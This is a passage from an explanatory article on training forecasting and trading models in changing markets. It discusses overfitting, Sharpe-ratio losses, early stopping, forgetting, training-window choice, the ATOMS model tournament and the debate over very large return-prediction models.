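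For slow trading models this is probably a minor problem. With β = 0.9 the gradients in the average are about nine steps old, which is short compared with a memory of 1,000 days. The delay matters more for a model that has to adapt within a few dozen steps. The theorems also assume a bowl-shaped loss, but a neural network's loss has many minima.

### Gradients that are mostly noise

In the pooled example, each day's gradient at w = 0 is proportional to x·y. Part of that product reflects the average link of 0.4b between falls and later returns, and the rest is that day's noise multiplied by x. With daily returns of about 1%, the useful part is only 0.04 times the size of the typical noise. Training usually computes each step from a small random batch of examples. With a batch of 32 days, the ratio rises to 0.23, and the step goes in the wrong direction about 41% of the time. The useful part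 equals one standard error at about 625 days of data.

Noise from the choice of batch is fairly harmless because it averages out over thousands of steps. Accidental patterns in a finite history do not average out, however often training passes over the same days. A linear regression with 50 useless inputs and 1,000 days of data will explain about 5% of the variance of returns in-sample, far more than the real signal usually does. On new data, its squared error will be about 5% higher than that of forecasting the average. Overfitting affects every learner, and more flexible models can fit more accidental patterns.

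Gradient descent can fit the noise in its training data before it learns the signal. *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2025) analyses a two-layer network that sorts examples into two classes. Half of each example is a fixed pattern whose sign gives the class, and the other half is random noise. The paper proves that when the pattern is weak enough (a signal-to-noise ratio below roughly one over the square root of the number of examples), the training loss falls almost to zero, but the network still misclassifies at least 24% of new examples.

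Each gradient step strengthens the network's response to the pattern that the training examples share, but also to the noise particular to each example. When the pattern is weak, the responses to the noise grow faster. Soon the network classifies every training example correctly by its noise, so the gradient shrinks and the response to the pattern stops growing before it becomes useful.

Huang and colleagues then made one change to the algorithm, flipping a small random share of the class labels at every step. Memorising fingerprints no longer helps, the response to the pattern keeps growing, and the error on new examples becomes very small. The data are the same in both cases, so the failure is due to plain gradient descent. Label flipping is less useful in markets, however, because the pattern in this model determines the class completely, whereas even a perfect forecaster of daily returns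 would leave almost all of their variance unexplained.

### Training on the Sharpe ratio

To train networks directly on the trading result, Saly-Kaufmann and colleagues used as their loss the negative of the annual Sharpe ratio,

L(θ) = −√252 · mean(R) / √(var(R) + ε),

where R is the series of daily portfolio returns that the network's positions would have earned, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Every part of the formula changes smoothly with the positions, and the positions change smoothly with the parameters, so gradient descent can work through the whole chain. They also divided each position by the asset's recent volatility, which stops turbulent assets from dominating the portfolio, and they left out trading costs during training.

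This loss ignores the overall size of the bets. Khubiyev, Semenov and colleagues (2025) point out in *Finance-Grounded Optimization For Algorithmic Trading* that multiplying every position by the same number leaves the ratio unchanged, so positions can grow enormously without penalty. Bounding the network's output, as Saly-Kaufmann and colleagues did, prevents this.

It is harder to stop a few extreme days from dominating training. A policy that makes 0.04% a day on average, with a standard deviation of 1%, has an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.63 over 250 trading days. If the market moves 8% on one of those days, the ratio for the year becomes 1.02 if the policy was on the right side and 0.11 if it was on the wrong side. A network can therefore gain 0.9 by changing its position on one day, perhaps by memorising whatever was unusual about the previous day's inputs. To gain as much from the other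 249 days, it would have to earn an extra 0.064% on each, about twice the average daily return of the S&P 500. Volatility scaling helps little when the shock follows a calm period, because the estimate of recent volatility is still low.

Wood, Roberts and Zohren (2026) defend the ratio in *DeePM*. For a fixed number of days, maximising it is the same as maximising the t-statistic of the average return, which is the number of standard errors by which that average exceeds zero. They argue that this penalises strategies whose profits come from lucky outliers, since an outlier raises the variance as well as the mean. The protection is weak, though, because in the example above a larger gain on the single day keeps raising the ratio until that gain reaches about 25%.

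Wood and colleagues report that training on the plain ratio often overfits periods of high returns, and they add a term for the worst periods. They calculate the ratio over batches that span several years because its value over a few weeks is too unstable to give a useful gradient. Extreme days are a problem for any learner, since heavy tails distort squared-error training too, but computing a ratio over short batches makes the problem worse.

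### Validation data have a regime of their own

A network that trains for too long fits more and more noise. Researchers usually guard against this with early stopping. They hold back a validation block, a stretch of data not used to compute gradients, and stop training when the loss on that block no longer improves. They also commonly use validation loss to choose hyperparameters, settings such as the step size or the number of layers.

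Early stopping assumes that the validation block resembles the future. In the pooled example, training moves w gradually from 0 toward 0.4b, and where it stops depends on the validation block, even with identical training data. If the block comes from a rebound market, validation loss falls at every step and training runs to the end. If the block comes from a slide market, validation loss rises from the first step, and early stopping keeps the untrained model with w = 0. If the block is 60% rebound and 40% slide, training stops halfway, at 0.2b.

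The same thing happens when researchers pick among finished models. Validation data from the 2010s would have favoured networks that relied on bonds as a hedge, and that hedge failed in 2022. Saly-Kaufmann and colleagues trained each network many times from different random starting weights and averaged the ten runs with the lowest validation loss. This is a sensible way to reduce noise, but it also favours runs suited to the validation years.

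Markets can change too quickly for a validation block to show it. In *Which Past Matters?*, Chalvatzis (2026) trained networks to forecast the returns of up to 1,000 US shares over periods from 5 minutes to two hours. He trained new networks each month, in most configurations using the latest two months to choose the number of epochs (passes through the training data). He then retrained from scratch with those two months included and froze the model for the following month. He scored the forecasts by their rank correlation with later returns, after removing the effect of common risk factors. For 5-minute forecasts averaged across all twelve configurations, the correlation was 3.72% in the first half of 2025, 0.28% in the second half and 1.01% in 2026 up to 20 October.

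Those figures show that a score from one half-year was a poor predictor of the next, even with monthly retraining. They can't show that early stopping caused the drop. The signal itself may have faded in late 2025, in which case no choice of epochs would have prevented the drop.

A longer block would cover more conditions but contain older ones. *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Han, Huang and Wang, 2024) splits the error in measuring a model's current quality into a bias from older periods and a statistical uncertainty that shrinks with more data. This uncertainty is large for a single policy, whose annual Sharpe ratio measured over two months has a standard error of about 2.4, several times the market's own ratio. Exact regression with tuned settings has the same difficulty as gradient descent, though the difficulty is smaller for methods with fewer settings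 to choose.

### Forgetting old regimes

Retraining from scratch keeps every regime in the window but takes a lot of computing. Continuing to train the existing network on new data takes less, but networks trained this way tend to lose what they had learned, quickly and drastically, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) credits the first demonstrations to work published in 1989 and 1990. In that work, simple networks learned one set of data and then another, and a small amount of training on the second set erased much of what they had learned from the first.

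In the one-parameter model, daily updates move w to −b during a long slide market. With a memory of 1,000 days, w takes 693 trading days to get back to zero after rebound markets return, so the policy bets in the wrong direction for nearly three years.

A model with one parameter can hold only one rule, so it must forget the old rule to learn a new one, however it is trained. A large network could keep several rules if its inputs identify the regime, but sequential gradient descent makes it forget them. The gradient comes only from the latest data, and the steps that improve the fit to those data change weights that the older rules also need. *Continual Learning Augmented Investment Decisions* (2018) describes a system that stored separate models of past market states and reused them when similar conditions recurred. It reports better results on international shares than a plain network achieved.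 This gain is consistent with forgetting having hurt the plain network's results, although the stored models may have helped in other ways.

Forgetting also sometimes helps a trading network, because retaining what it learned from the market before decimalisation makes it perform worse. Forgetting is harmful when the network loses what it learned about market regimes that later return.

### Losing the ability to learn

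Continued training can also make a network slower to learn anything new. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) distinguishes this loss of plasticity from catastrophic forgetting and regards the ability to keep learning as more fundamental than avoiding forgetting. *Addressing Loss of Plasticity and Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2024) found both problems in networks trained on a stream of examples, one at a time, with Adam, a popular version of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each parameter.

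*Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues, 2025) explains why ordinary training does not repair the damage. It identifies two states that gradient descent cannot move a network's weights out of. In the first, units are frozen. A common type of unit outputs zero whenever its input is negative, so if new data make the input negative for every example, the unit's gradient is also zero and its weights stop changing. In the second, units have become copies of each other. Identical units receive identical gradients, so they remain identical, and the network behaves like a smaller one.

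Training can also go wrong when a model starts from old weights, which is known as warm-starting. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) notes that a warm-started network may fit its new training data and still do worse on unseen examples. A trader who updates last month's network would not see this problem in the training loss.

How much this affects trading models is uncertain. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) trained networks on a sequence of tasks, each of which gave images of handwritten digits new random labels. A plain network went from fitting every label to guessing at random after 50 tasks. When the old labels blended into the new ones in steps of 2%, accuracy stayed nearly perfect. In a milder test that rearranged the images' pixels, accuracy on new images fell by only about 10% over 100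 abrupt changes.

In their theory, this happens because the network's weights still lie close to a good solution after a small change, and gradient descent can follow it. Market relationships that drift over years resemble the gradual case. A crisis is abrupt, but it seldom breaks every relationship at once as random relabelling does. The experiments used images and synthetic text with strong signals, so they are only a rough guide to the effect in weak-signal data. A trader can avoid the problem by starting from new random weights at each retraining, as Chalvatzis did.

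### Extra difficulties in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent takes actions, receives rewards and adjusts its policy to increase the total reward over time. For trading, the state might contain recent returns and current holdings, the action is a new portfolio, and the reward is the next day's profit after costs. Reinforcement learning has done best where an agent can practise as often as it likes, as in board games, but there is only one market history. An agent that goes through the same ten years a thousand times takes 2.5 million steps but sees only about 2,500 different days.

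Bendatu and Lu (2026), in *Portfolio Reinforcement Learning with Scenario-Context Rollout*, emphasise that an agent trained on recorded prices cannot try an action in the market to see what happens. This matters less for a small trader, because the recorded price change is enough to calculate what a larger or smaller holding would have earned. But the record shows only one of the ways each day could have gone, so a policy that fits it closely may be fitting chance events.

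Many agents also learn a value function, V(s), an estimate of the total future reward from state s. They update it by bootstrapping, which means using one estimate to correct another:

V(s) ← V(s) + α·[r + δ·V(s′) − V(s)].

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, α is the step size, and δ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Because the old estimate appears in its own target, outdated values persist. Suppose there is only one state, δ is 0.99, and the average reward is 0.05% a day, so the true value is 5%. If the market then changes and the average reward falls to −0.05%, the true value becomes −5%. With α = 0.1, a simple running average of rewards would mostly adapt in about ten days, but each update to the value estimate closes only α·(1 − δ), or 0.1%, of the gap, so the estimate needs 693 updates just to reach zero. Agents can make many updates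 a day from a replay buffer, a store of past transitions, but this speeds up the correction only if the stored transitions date from after the change.

Simulated scenarios can add variety, but they can also make updates inconsistent, a problem that Bendatu and Lu analyse. For example, the agent's reward may come from a simulated crash of 5% while its next state comes from the historical record, in which the market rose 1% that day. The update then combines the profit from one future with the value of another. They prove that such updates generally settle on different values than a consistent scenario would give. To reduce the problem, they blend the recorded next state with one calculated from the simulated returns, which accepts some bias in exchange for less variance. A network trained directly on the Sharpe ratio has no value estimates, so it avoids both the slow correction and the mismatch.

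Most simulators also replay recorded prices whatever the agent does. Bendatu and Lu charge a cost that rises with the amount traded, but the next day's recorded returns are the same for every action. In a real market, buying pushes the price up. A common rule of thumb is that the price moves by the share's daily volatility multiplied by the square root of the order's portion of the day's trading volume. By that rule, an order for 1% of the volume in a share with 2% volatility moves the price by 0.2%, while the pooled model in the earlier example predicts a gain of only 0.08% after a 2% fall.

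Any policy fitted to recorded prices leaves out its own effect on them, whether or not it was trained by reinforcement learning. But an agent that looks for the most profitable action in a simulator will exploit the simulator's errors, and a simulator that allows free trading in unlimited size is easy to exploit. Leaving out the policy's effect on prices matters more when many funds place similar orders at once, as in August 2007.

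## How much history should a model learn from?

A trader who retrains a model has to decide how far back the training data should go. An expanding window keeps all the available history. A rolling window has a fixed length, such as the last five years, and drops old data as new data arrive. In the example of a drifting average return, the step size of gradient descent determined how much history the estimate used, giving it a memory of about 1,000 days. With a full forecasting model, the best window length also depends on how complex the model is.

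### Why data from before a break can help

*Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) showed that after a sudden change in the market, or break, it is often a mistake to discard all earlier data. Older data bias the estimate towards an outdated value, but they also make it less noisy by adding observations. If the break is small, the reduction in noise can outweigh the bias.

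For a regression with one predictor, they derived the expected squared error of the next forecast:

σ² + ω²·(β₁ − β₂)²·v₁(v₁ + 2)/(v(v + 2)) + σ²/(v − 2).

Here σ² is the variance of the noise, ω² is the variance of the predictor, and β₁ and β₂ are the coefficients before and after the break. The window contains v observations, of which v₁ come from before the break. The middle term is the bias, which grows with v₁. The last term comes from noise in the estimate and shrinks as v grows.

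Suppose the predictor and the noise both have a standard deviation of 1% a day. Before the break, a predictor value of 1% came with an extra return of 0.1% on average. The break happened 250 trading days ago. For three sizes of break, the table gives the avoidable part of the squared error (the last two terms of the formula) as a percentage of the noise variance.

| Days used from before the break | Link halves | Link disappears | Link reverses |
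|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 60 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 0.24 | 0.72 | 2.64 |

If the link halves, the best window includes about 1,000 old days. If it disappears, the best window includes about 60, and if it reverses, about 13. A link of half the old strength explains only 0.25% of the variance, while the estimation error of a model fitted to the 250 new days alone is 0.40%, so that model does worse than a forecast of zero. Adding 1,000 old days makes it very slightly better than a forecast of zero.

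Old data are also more useful when noise rises at the break, because each day from the calmer period is more informative. If only the noise rises and the relationship being learned stays the same, it is best to keep all the data. A jump in volatility alone is therefore no reason to shorten the window, although traders notice it first.

The formula assumes that the predictor is unrelated to past and future noise. Many financial predictors violate this assumption, including an asset's own past returns. Pesaran and Timmermann accept that it is often unrealistic but use it to make the trade-off easy to see.

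### Choosing a window when nobody knows the break

The calculation above requires the date and size of the break, which a trader doesn't know. Pesaran and Timmermann compared several practical methods on 5,000 simulated series for each kind of break. In one set of simulations, each series had 100 observations with a break halfway, and the benchmark was an expanding window.

When the coefficient rose from 1 to 1.5, a model fitted only to data after the true break had a squared error 20% lower than the benchmark. Estimating the break date reduced the gain to 14%, while averaging forecasts from many windows, without trying to find the break, cut the error by 17%. When the coefficient doubled, estimating the date cut the error by 51% and averaging cut it by 45%. A large break is easy to locate, so estimating its date works better than averaging. These simulated relationships are far stronger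 than any in stock returns, which suggests that most breaks in return prediction resemble the small break.

Looking for breaks can increase error when the link has not changed. In simulations where only the noise changed, rising three-quarters of the way through the series, using only the data after the estimated break raised the squared error by 21%. The method that explicitly balanced bias against noise was usually slightly worse than discarding the old data, because it also required estimating the size of the break.

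*Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) describes a method for selecting the window based on the data. It rejects a long window if the resulting estimate fits recent data clearly worse than the estimate from a shorter one. In the paper's example, the average of a series changed 250 days ago, and the candidate windows are the last 250 days and the last 500. The 500-day average is halfway between the old and new averages, so its extra squared error on the recent data is about a quarter of the square of the change in the average. If that error exceeds a threshold, the method selects the 250-day window.

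The method is much better suited to forecasting risk than returns. Suppose the average daily return falls from 0.03% to −0.03%, turning a good market into a bad one. A quarter of the squared change is 0.0009 squared percentage points, but with daily noise of 1%, chance alone produces an average gap of 0.002 when nothing has changed. So no sensible threshold would detect the fall.

A forecaster can give old observations less weight instead of choosing a cut-off date. According to *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* (2024), if the link between predictors and outcomes changes often by small amounts, the best weights decline roughly exponentially with age, a pattern that a small constant step size produces. If the link changes rarely but by a lot, the best weights are constant within each regime and differ between regimes. The paper concludes that there seems to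 be no fully satisfactory way to choose a window or weights. It notes that short windows failed in the financial crisis because they contained no earlier turbulence.

The choice is even harder when the data contain several breaks. Pesaran and Timmermann point out that if a coefficient keeps moving in one direction, the oldest data are the least useful. If it returns to a former value, old data can be more useful than recent data. An expanding window therefore suits recurring changes, such as recessions, and a rolling window suits permanent ones, such as the move to pricing shares in cents.

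### Complex models need longer windows

Capponi and colleagues extended this trade-off from linear regressions to almost any forecasting model. Their main theorem limits a model's excess error E, which is its expected squared error today minus that of the best possible forecast. For a model f̂ fitted to the last k periods, with probability at least 1 − δ,

E(f̂) ≲ min E(f) + M²·(r + log(1/δ)/n) + M²·max TV(P(τ), P(t)).

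The symbol ≲ means "at most a constant multiple of", and M is an upper limit on the size of returns and forecasts. The three terms are as follows.

- **Misspecification**, min E(f), is the excess error of the best model f in the chosen class, such as the best linear rule. It is large when the class is too simple for the real pattern.
- **Statistical uncertainty** depends on n, the number of training examples, and on r, which measures how easily models in the class can fit random noise. For a linear model with d inputs, r is at most proportional to d/n.
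- **Non-stationarity** is the largest distance between today's distribution, P(t), and the distribution P(τ) in any period of the window. The distance is total variation (TV), the biggest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If 5% of past days were crisis days, 40% of current days are, and crisis days are unmistakable, the distance is 0.35.

If the market never changed, the third term would be zero and a longer window would always help. In a changing market, a longer window reduces the second term but may raise the third. A more complex model reduces the first term but raises the second, so it needs more history, and the extra history may be out of date.

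### A linear model against a flexible one

Capponi and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an artificial market that provides one observation per period. The input x lies between 0 and 1, and the average return is

c(t)·x + γ·sin(2πx).

The slope c(t) changes by η each period, and γ is the size of a wave that a straight line can't fit. The noise has a variance of 1. The two candidates are a linear model and a kernel model, which can fit any smooth curve, including the wave.

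With a training window of length k, the linear model's error is about γ² from misspecification, 1/k from uncertainty and kη from non-stationarity. The sum of the last two is smallest when k is about η^(−1/2), which gives a total error of about γ² + η^(1/2). The kernel model has no misspecification, but its uncertainty falls more slowly, as k^(−2/3), so its best window is about η^(−3/5) and its error is about η^(2/5).

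With a drift of η = 0.0001, and ignoring constants, the linear model should use about 100 periods and the kernel model about 250. Their errors are then γ² + 0.01 and 0.025, so the linear model has the lower error if γ is below about 0.12. If γ is 0.1, for example, its error is 0.02. With the same γ and drift a hundred times slower, the kernel model has the lower error, 0.004 compared with 0.011 for the linear model. Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2023), in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, argue that models with more parameters than observations predict returns better than simple ones, but in this example the advantage of complexity depends on how fast the market changes.

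### Is the cost of change unavoidable?

Capponi and colleagues also prove that no method can remove the third term in every market. Suppose one input value occurs 10% of the time and was always followed by a return of zero in the past. Today it is followed by a return of +1 in one market and −1 in another. The training data are the same for both markets, so any method makes the same forecast g in both. The squared error is (g − 1)² in one market and (g + 1)² in the other, and the larger is at least 1. The average error over all inputs is therefore at least 0.1 in one of the markets, which equals the total variation distance between past and present. Poudel used the same kind of argument for crises that are missing from the training data.

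This result covers the worst case, in which the market changes as harmfully as possible and leaves no trace in the training data. Ordinary changes can do much less damage than the distance suggests. If volatility doubles from 1% to 2% a day and nothing else changes, the distance between the two normal distributions is 0.32, yet Pesaran and Timmermann's result implies that a forecaster should keep the old data. The bound is also too loose to be useful numerically. If daily returns can reach 10%, then M² multiplied by 0.32 is eight times the variance of returns at the higher volatility.

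An appendix gives a sharper version of the theorem that replaces total variation with separate terms for covariate shift and concept drift, the latter measured by its average squared size. For a small change in the slope, total variation grows in proportion to the change, but the error from using the outdated slope grows with the square of the change.

In the artificial market, the sharper version replaces kη with k²η². At η = 0.0001, the best window grows to about 460 periods for the linear model, more than four times as long as before, and to about 1,000 for the kernel model, four times as long. The errors fall to about γ² + 0.002 and 0.01, respectively, so the linear model has the lower error only if γ is below about 0.09. The trade-off remains, but the original bound overstates the harm from old data in this example, and at γ = 0.1 it leads to the wrong choice of model.

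### A tournament between models

A trader can't use the theorem to choose a training window, because nobody can measure how far today's distribution is from past ones. Capponi and colleagues therefore choose models by their recent forecasting performance. Each month they fit many candidates, which differ in type, settings and training window, and compare them on validation data. Validation data also go out of date, so the procedure must include a way to choose how much validation history to use.

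For each pair of models, the procedure chooses how many months of validation data to use. On each validation day, it subtracts one model's squared error from the other's, and it averages these differences over the last ℓ months. For each possible ℓ, it estimates two kinds of error. It estimates the error from limited data as the margin of error of the average. It estimates the error from stale data as the largest gap between that average and the average over any shorter period, after subtracting both margins of error. It picks the ℓ with the smallest total.

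Suppose model A beat model B by 0.4 units over the last 6 months, with a margin of error of 0.1, but B beat A by 0.3 over the last 60 months, with a margin of 0.05. The two averages differ by 0.7, and the margins account for only 0.15 of that, so the procedure assigns the longer period a stale-data error of 0.55. Adding its margin gives a total error of 0.60. The shorter period's total error is 0.10, so the procedure uses that period and picks A. If A had also won by 0.3 over the 60 months, the margins would account for the whole difference, and the procedure would use the longer period.

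Comparing models in pairs reduces noise, because a crash that hurts both forecasts on the same day largely cancels out. But 168 candidates, roughly the number in the main test, make about 14,000 pairs. To avoid comparing every pair, the procedure picks one model at random and compares it with all the others. The models that beat it advance to the next round, and if none does, it wins the tournament. The expected number of comparisons grows only in proportion to the number of candidates.

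Capponi and colleagues call the procedure ATOMS and prove that its choice is nearly as good as the best candidate in hindsight. The extra error depends on the best possible compromise between using older validation data, which may be stale, and using only recent data, which is limited.

### The test on US industries

The main test used daily returns on 17 portfolios of US shares, one for each industry, from September 1987 to November 2016, and forecasts began in January 1990. The 129 predictors included economic factors, portfolios built from company characteristics and the industries' own lagged returns. The candidate models were random forests (averages of many decision trees) and three kinds of linear model, with training windows from one month to the full history.

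A preliminary comparison showed the trade-off in real data. In each of the three recessions in the sample, a linear model trained on the last 64 months beat a random forest trained on all history in more than half of the industries.

In the main test, some competing methods chose from the same candidates but used a fixed validation window. Others used cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the last 36 months for testing, or a two-regime model of the kind Hamilton introduced. The table gives the out-of-sample R² relative to a forecast of zero, averaged over the industries.

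| Method | 1990–2016 | 1990 recession | 2001 recession | 2007–2009 recession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATOMS | 0.049 | 0.027 | 0.125 | 0.041 |
| Fixed, 32 months | 0.022 | 0.009 | 0.096 | −0.001 |
| Fixed, 128 months | 0.041 | −0.031 | 0.123 | 0.035 |
| Fixed, all history | 0.043 | −0.031 | 0.117 | 0.039 |
| Cross-validation | 0.035 | −0.009 | 0.071 | 0.014 |
| Two regimes | −0.026 | −0.441 | 0.081 | −0.008 |

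ATOMS beat the best fixed window by 14% over the whole period. Capponi and colleagues reported gains of 14–23% over standard rolling windows in the first version of their paper, in December 2025. The clearest success was in 1990, when Iraq's invasion of Kuwait caused an oil shock unlike anything in the data since 1987. But that result covers only five months, and the industries tend to rise and fall together. The R² was −0.019 when measured against the average return of those five months, which nobody could have known in advance, though every rival did worse.

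In the later recessions, ATOMS was barely ahead of the best fixed window. The best length changed from 32 months in 1990 to 128 months in 2001 and all history in 2007–2009. One reason may be that an earlier crisis resembles the current one more than the calm months just before it. The results also don't fit well with the paper's explanation that ATOMS did well in 2001 by shortening its validation window, since the shortest of the three fixed windows did worst.

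The two-regime model was a weak baseline in 1990. Capponi and colleagues suggest that it failed partly because it had to estimate more than 250 coefficients from about 700 days of data.

### How much the gain is worth

A portfolio that weighted the industries by forecast return and risk had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.33 with ATOMS and 0.30 with the best fixed window, or about 1.15 and 1.05 a year. If the two portfolios' returns had a correlation of 0.9, the annual gap of 0.1 over 27 years would be little more than one standard error. The gain almost vanished in a simpler portfolio that held equal amounts of every industry and used only the sign of each forecast, with ratios of 0.359 and 0.354.

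Each ratio is also an average of Sharpe ratios calculated separately for each month from daily returns, so it isn't directly comparable with an ordinary Sharpe ratio. An equally weighted portfolio of all 17 industries scored 0.239 on this measure, or about 0.83 annualized, well above the 0.5 that Engle's figures give for the S&P 500.

The paper assumed trading costs close to zero. It charged 4 basis points (hundredths of one percent) divided by 252 for each unit of trading. The first portfolio traded about twelve times its own size each month, so its costs were about 0.2 basis points a month. At one basis point per unit, still a low price, they would be 12 basis points a month, or about 1.4% a year. ATOMS traded slightly less than the fixed-window methods, so higher costs would not remove its advantage over them, but would reduce the profits of all the methods.

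The formal guarantee doesn't fully cover the procedure as Capponi and colleagues ran it. The theory assumes that returns in different months are independent, or at least independent given the state of the market. If errors cluster as volatility does, the margins of error are too narrow, and the procedure may mistake noise for change and shorten the window too readily. The theory also requires a setting based on the largest possible return, but the experiments used about one hundredth of the value implied by the largest return before 1990. Doubling or halving the value they used hardly changed the results.

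Another weakness is that, each month, the researchers picked 20% of the trading days at random for validation and trained on the rest. A model trained on last month's data is therefore validated partly on other days from the same month, which is easier than forecasting the next month. This doesn't contaminate the reported results, because the test months come later, but it may favour models that fit recent months too closely.

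The sample ends in November 2016, so the test leaves out the 2020 crash and the 2022 rate rises, two of the sharpest market changes since the financial crisis.

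## Do very large models escape the problem?

Under the theorem of Capponi and colleagues, a more complex model needs a longer training window, which brings in outdated data. Kelly and colleagues seemed to largely avoid this trade-off. They reported in the *Journal of Finance* in 2024 that a model with 12,000 parameters could time the US stock market after training on only twelve months of returns. Data that recent have had little time to go out of date. Other economists soon disputed whether the model had learned anything from those twelve months.

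### Twelve thousand parameters, twelve months

Each month, Kelly and colleagues forecast the next month's return on an index of US shares, using data from 1926 to 2020. They started from 15 predictors: 14 of the economic indicators that Welch and Goyal had examined, and the previous month's market return. To build larger models from the same information, they used random Fourier features. These come in pairs,

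sin(γ·w′G) and cos(γ·w′G),

where G is the list of 15 predictors, w is a list of 15 random weights, and w′G is the weighted sum. The bandwidth γ, which they set to 2, controls how quickly the waves rise and fall as the predictors change. Drawing 6,000 lists of weights gives 12,000 features. A regression on enough of these features can approximate any smooth curve. It amounts to a two-layer neural network whose first layer stays random.

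Kelly and colleagues fitted the coefficients by ridge regression, which minimises the average squared error plus a penalty equal to z times the sum of the squared coefficients. A larger z keeps the coefficients closer to zero, which is called shrinkage. The strategy then held a position in the index proportional to the forecast. Because the features are random, the researchers repeated the procedure with 1,000 sets of weights and averaged the performance scores.

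Kelly and colleagues' theorem concerns an analyst who doesn't know the true function linking predictors to returns and approximates it with P features. Adding features improves the approximation but makes the estimates noisier. They proved that, with the right amount of shrinkage, the better approximation outweighs the noise. Expected forecast accuracy and portfolio performance keep rising as P grows beyond the number of observations, so the analyst should use the largest model she can compute. The proof assumes that one unchanging function generates both the training returns and the later ones, so it doesn't cover concept drift.

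In the historical data, Kelly and colleagues found that the largest model with the heaviest penalty had a Sharpe ratio of 0.47. After removing market exposure, its information ratio (alpha divided by the volatility of the returns that the market doesn't explain) was 0.31, with a t-statistic of 2.9. It reduced its position before 14 of the 15 recessions in the test period. Most of their models had a negative out-of-sample R², but they consider R² a poor guide to profit. If every forecast is ten times too large, the squared error is large, but every position is also ten times too large, so the Sharpe ratio is unchanged.

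The paper's own comparison with a plain linear regression on the 15 original predictors suggests that, with 12 months of training data, most of the large model's gain came from shrinkage rather than complexity. Without a penalty, the linear model had a Sharpe ratio of −0.11 and a worst loss of 98 standard deviations. With the same heavy penalty as the large model, it had a Sharpe ratio of 0.46 and an information ratio of 0.33. The large model's 12,000 features did capture some return that the linear model missed, and their lead in information ratio was clearer with five-year and ten-year training windows.

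### Why a perfect fit need not be fatal

With 12 observations and 12,000 coefficients, infinitely many solutions fit the training returns exactly. As the ridge penalty approaches zero, the regression converges to the solution with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, so some shrinkage remains even without a penalty.

Suppose a model is trained on one month, which has a return of 2% and feature values whose squares add up to 1. The smallest coefficients that fit this month exactly are each 2% times the corresponding feature's value. The forecast for a new month is 2% times the overlap between the two months, which is the sum of the products of their values for each feature. If the months have nothing in common, the overlap with P features is typically about 1/√P. That is 0.1 with 100 features, giving a forecast of about 0.2%, and 0.01 with 10,000 features, giving a forecast of about 0.02%.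 The larger model fits the noise in the training month perfectly, but that noise hardly affects its forecasts.

The worst case is a model with about as many parameters as observations. It can fit every return, but in almost only one way, so its coefficients can become very large. The linear regression with 15 predictors and 12 months was close to that point. Beyond it, forecast error falls again as the model gains parameters, a pattern called double descent. Statisticians call it benign overfitting when a model fits its training data perfectly and still forecasts well.

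### A momentum rule built from twelve returns

In real data, neighbouring months have a lot in common, so their overlap is not close to zero. Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, examined what follows from this. Whenever parameters outnumber observations and there is no penalty, the forecast is a weighted sum of the training returns, with weights that depend on how similar each training month is to the current one. With thousands of random Fourier features, the overlap between two months approaches

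exp(−γ²d²/2),

where d is the distance between their predictor values. With γ = 2, it is 0.61 at a distance of 0.5, 0.14 at a distance of 1 and almost zero at a distance of 2.

With many decades of data, this would be a reasonable method. The model would find past months when interest rates and dividends resembled today's, and average the returns that followed. In a window of only 12 months, however, the most similar month is usually the latest one, because most of the predictors move slowly. Recent returns therefore get the largest weights, which produces a momentum strategy that buys after prices have risen. When the predictors are volatile, the months are less alike, so the weights shrink and the strategy reduces its position. Nagel argues that this explains why the strategy cuts its position before recessions.

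To test the idea, he replaced the 12,000 features with a simple formula. It weights the latest return by 12/78, the one before by 11/78 and so on down to 1/78, then divides the total by the recent variance of the predictors. The formula had an information ratio of 0.39, compared with 0.26 for the large model in his replication. Controlling for the formula's returns removed about two-thirds of the large model's alpha, and the remaining alpha had a t-statistic of 0.95. Both strategies made almost all their gains before the 1970s.

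Nagel then altered the data. In one experiment, he added a random component to the market's returns so that rises tended to be followed by falls. The large model kept buying after rises and had an information ratio of −0.19. In another, he randomly flipped the signs of the monthly surprises in the predictors, which destroyed most of their information about the market's direction but preserved their persistence and volatility. The information ratio barely fell, from 0.26 to 0.23. The second result is more damaging because a strategy that had learned from the predictors should have performed much worse once they became mostly meaningless. It isn't conclusive, though, since the predictors' volatility may itself carry information about returns.

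He also calculated how much an analyst could in principle learn from 12 months of data. Twelve observations can reveal at most 12 directions in a space of 12,000. In an artificial market with the noise level of Kelly and colleagues' example, where all 12,000 features matter and the analyst uses exactly those features, the achievable annual Sharpe ratio is 0.017. Without noise, it is still only about 0.10. The calculation spreads the signal evenly over unrelated features, and a signal concentrated in a few directions would be easier to learn. Even so, 0.017 is far below the observed 0.3 or more.

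### The missing intercept and noisy predictors

Daniel Buncic objected in 2025 to two details of the procedure. One was that Kelly and colleagues had left out the intercept, the constant that captures the average return in an ordinary regression. Shares have risen on average, so without a constant the feature coefficients have to account for that rise as well as for changes in expected returns. According to Coqueret and Laguerre, adding a constant reversed the pattern, so that performance fell as complexity increased.

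Buncic also objected that Kelly and colleagues scored each of the 1,000 random models separately and then averaged the scores. This makes small models look bad, because a model with only a few random features is very noisy. Nagel notes that averaging the forecasts first and then scoring the combined forecast removes the advantage of complexity.

Álvaro Cartea, Qi Jin and Yuantao Shi pointed out that errors in the predictors can limit the benefit of adding features. Random Fourier features can magnify such errors. Suppose each of the 15 predictors is wrong by a fifth of a standard deviation. The errors add up in the weighted sum, and with γ = 2 they typically shift the wave by about a quarter of a cycle, enough to turn a peak into a zero. Adding more features doesn't average the errors out, because all the features are built from the same faulty inputs.

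### When the link itself changes

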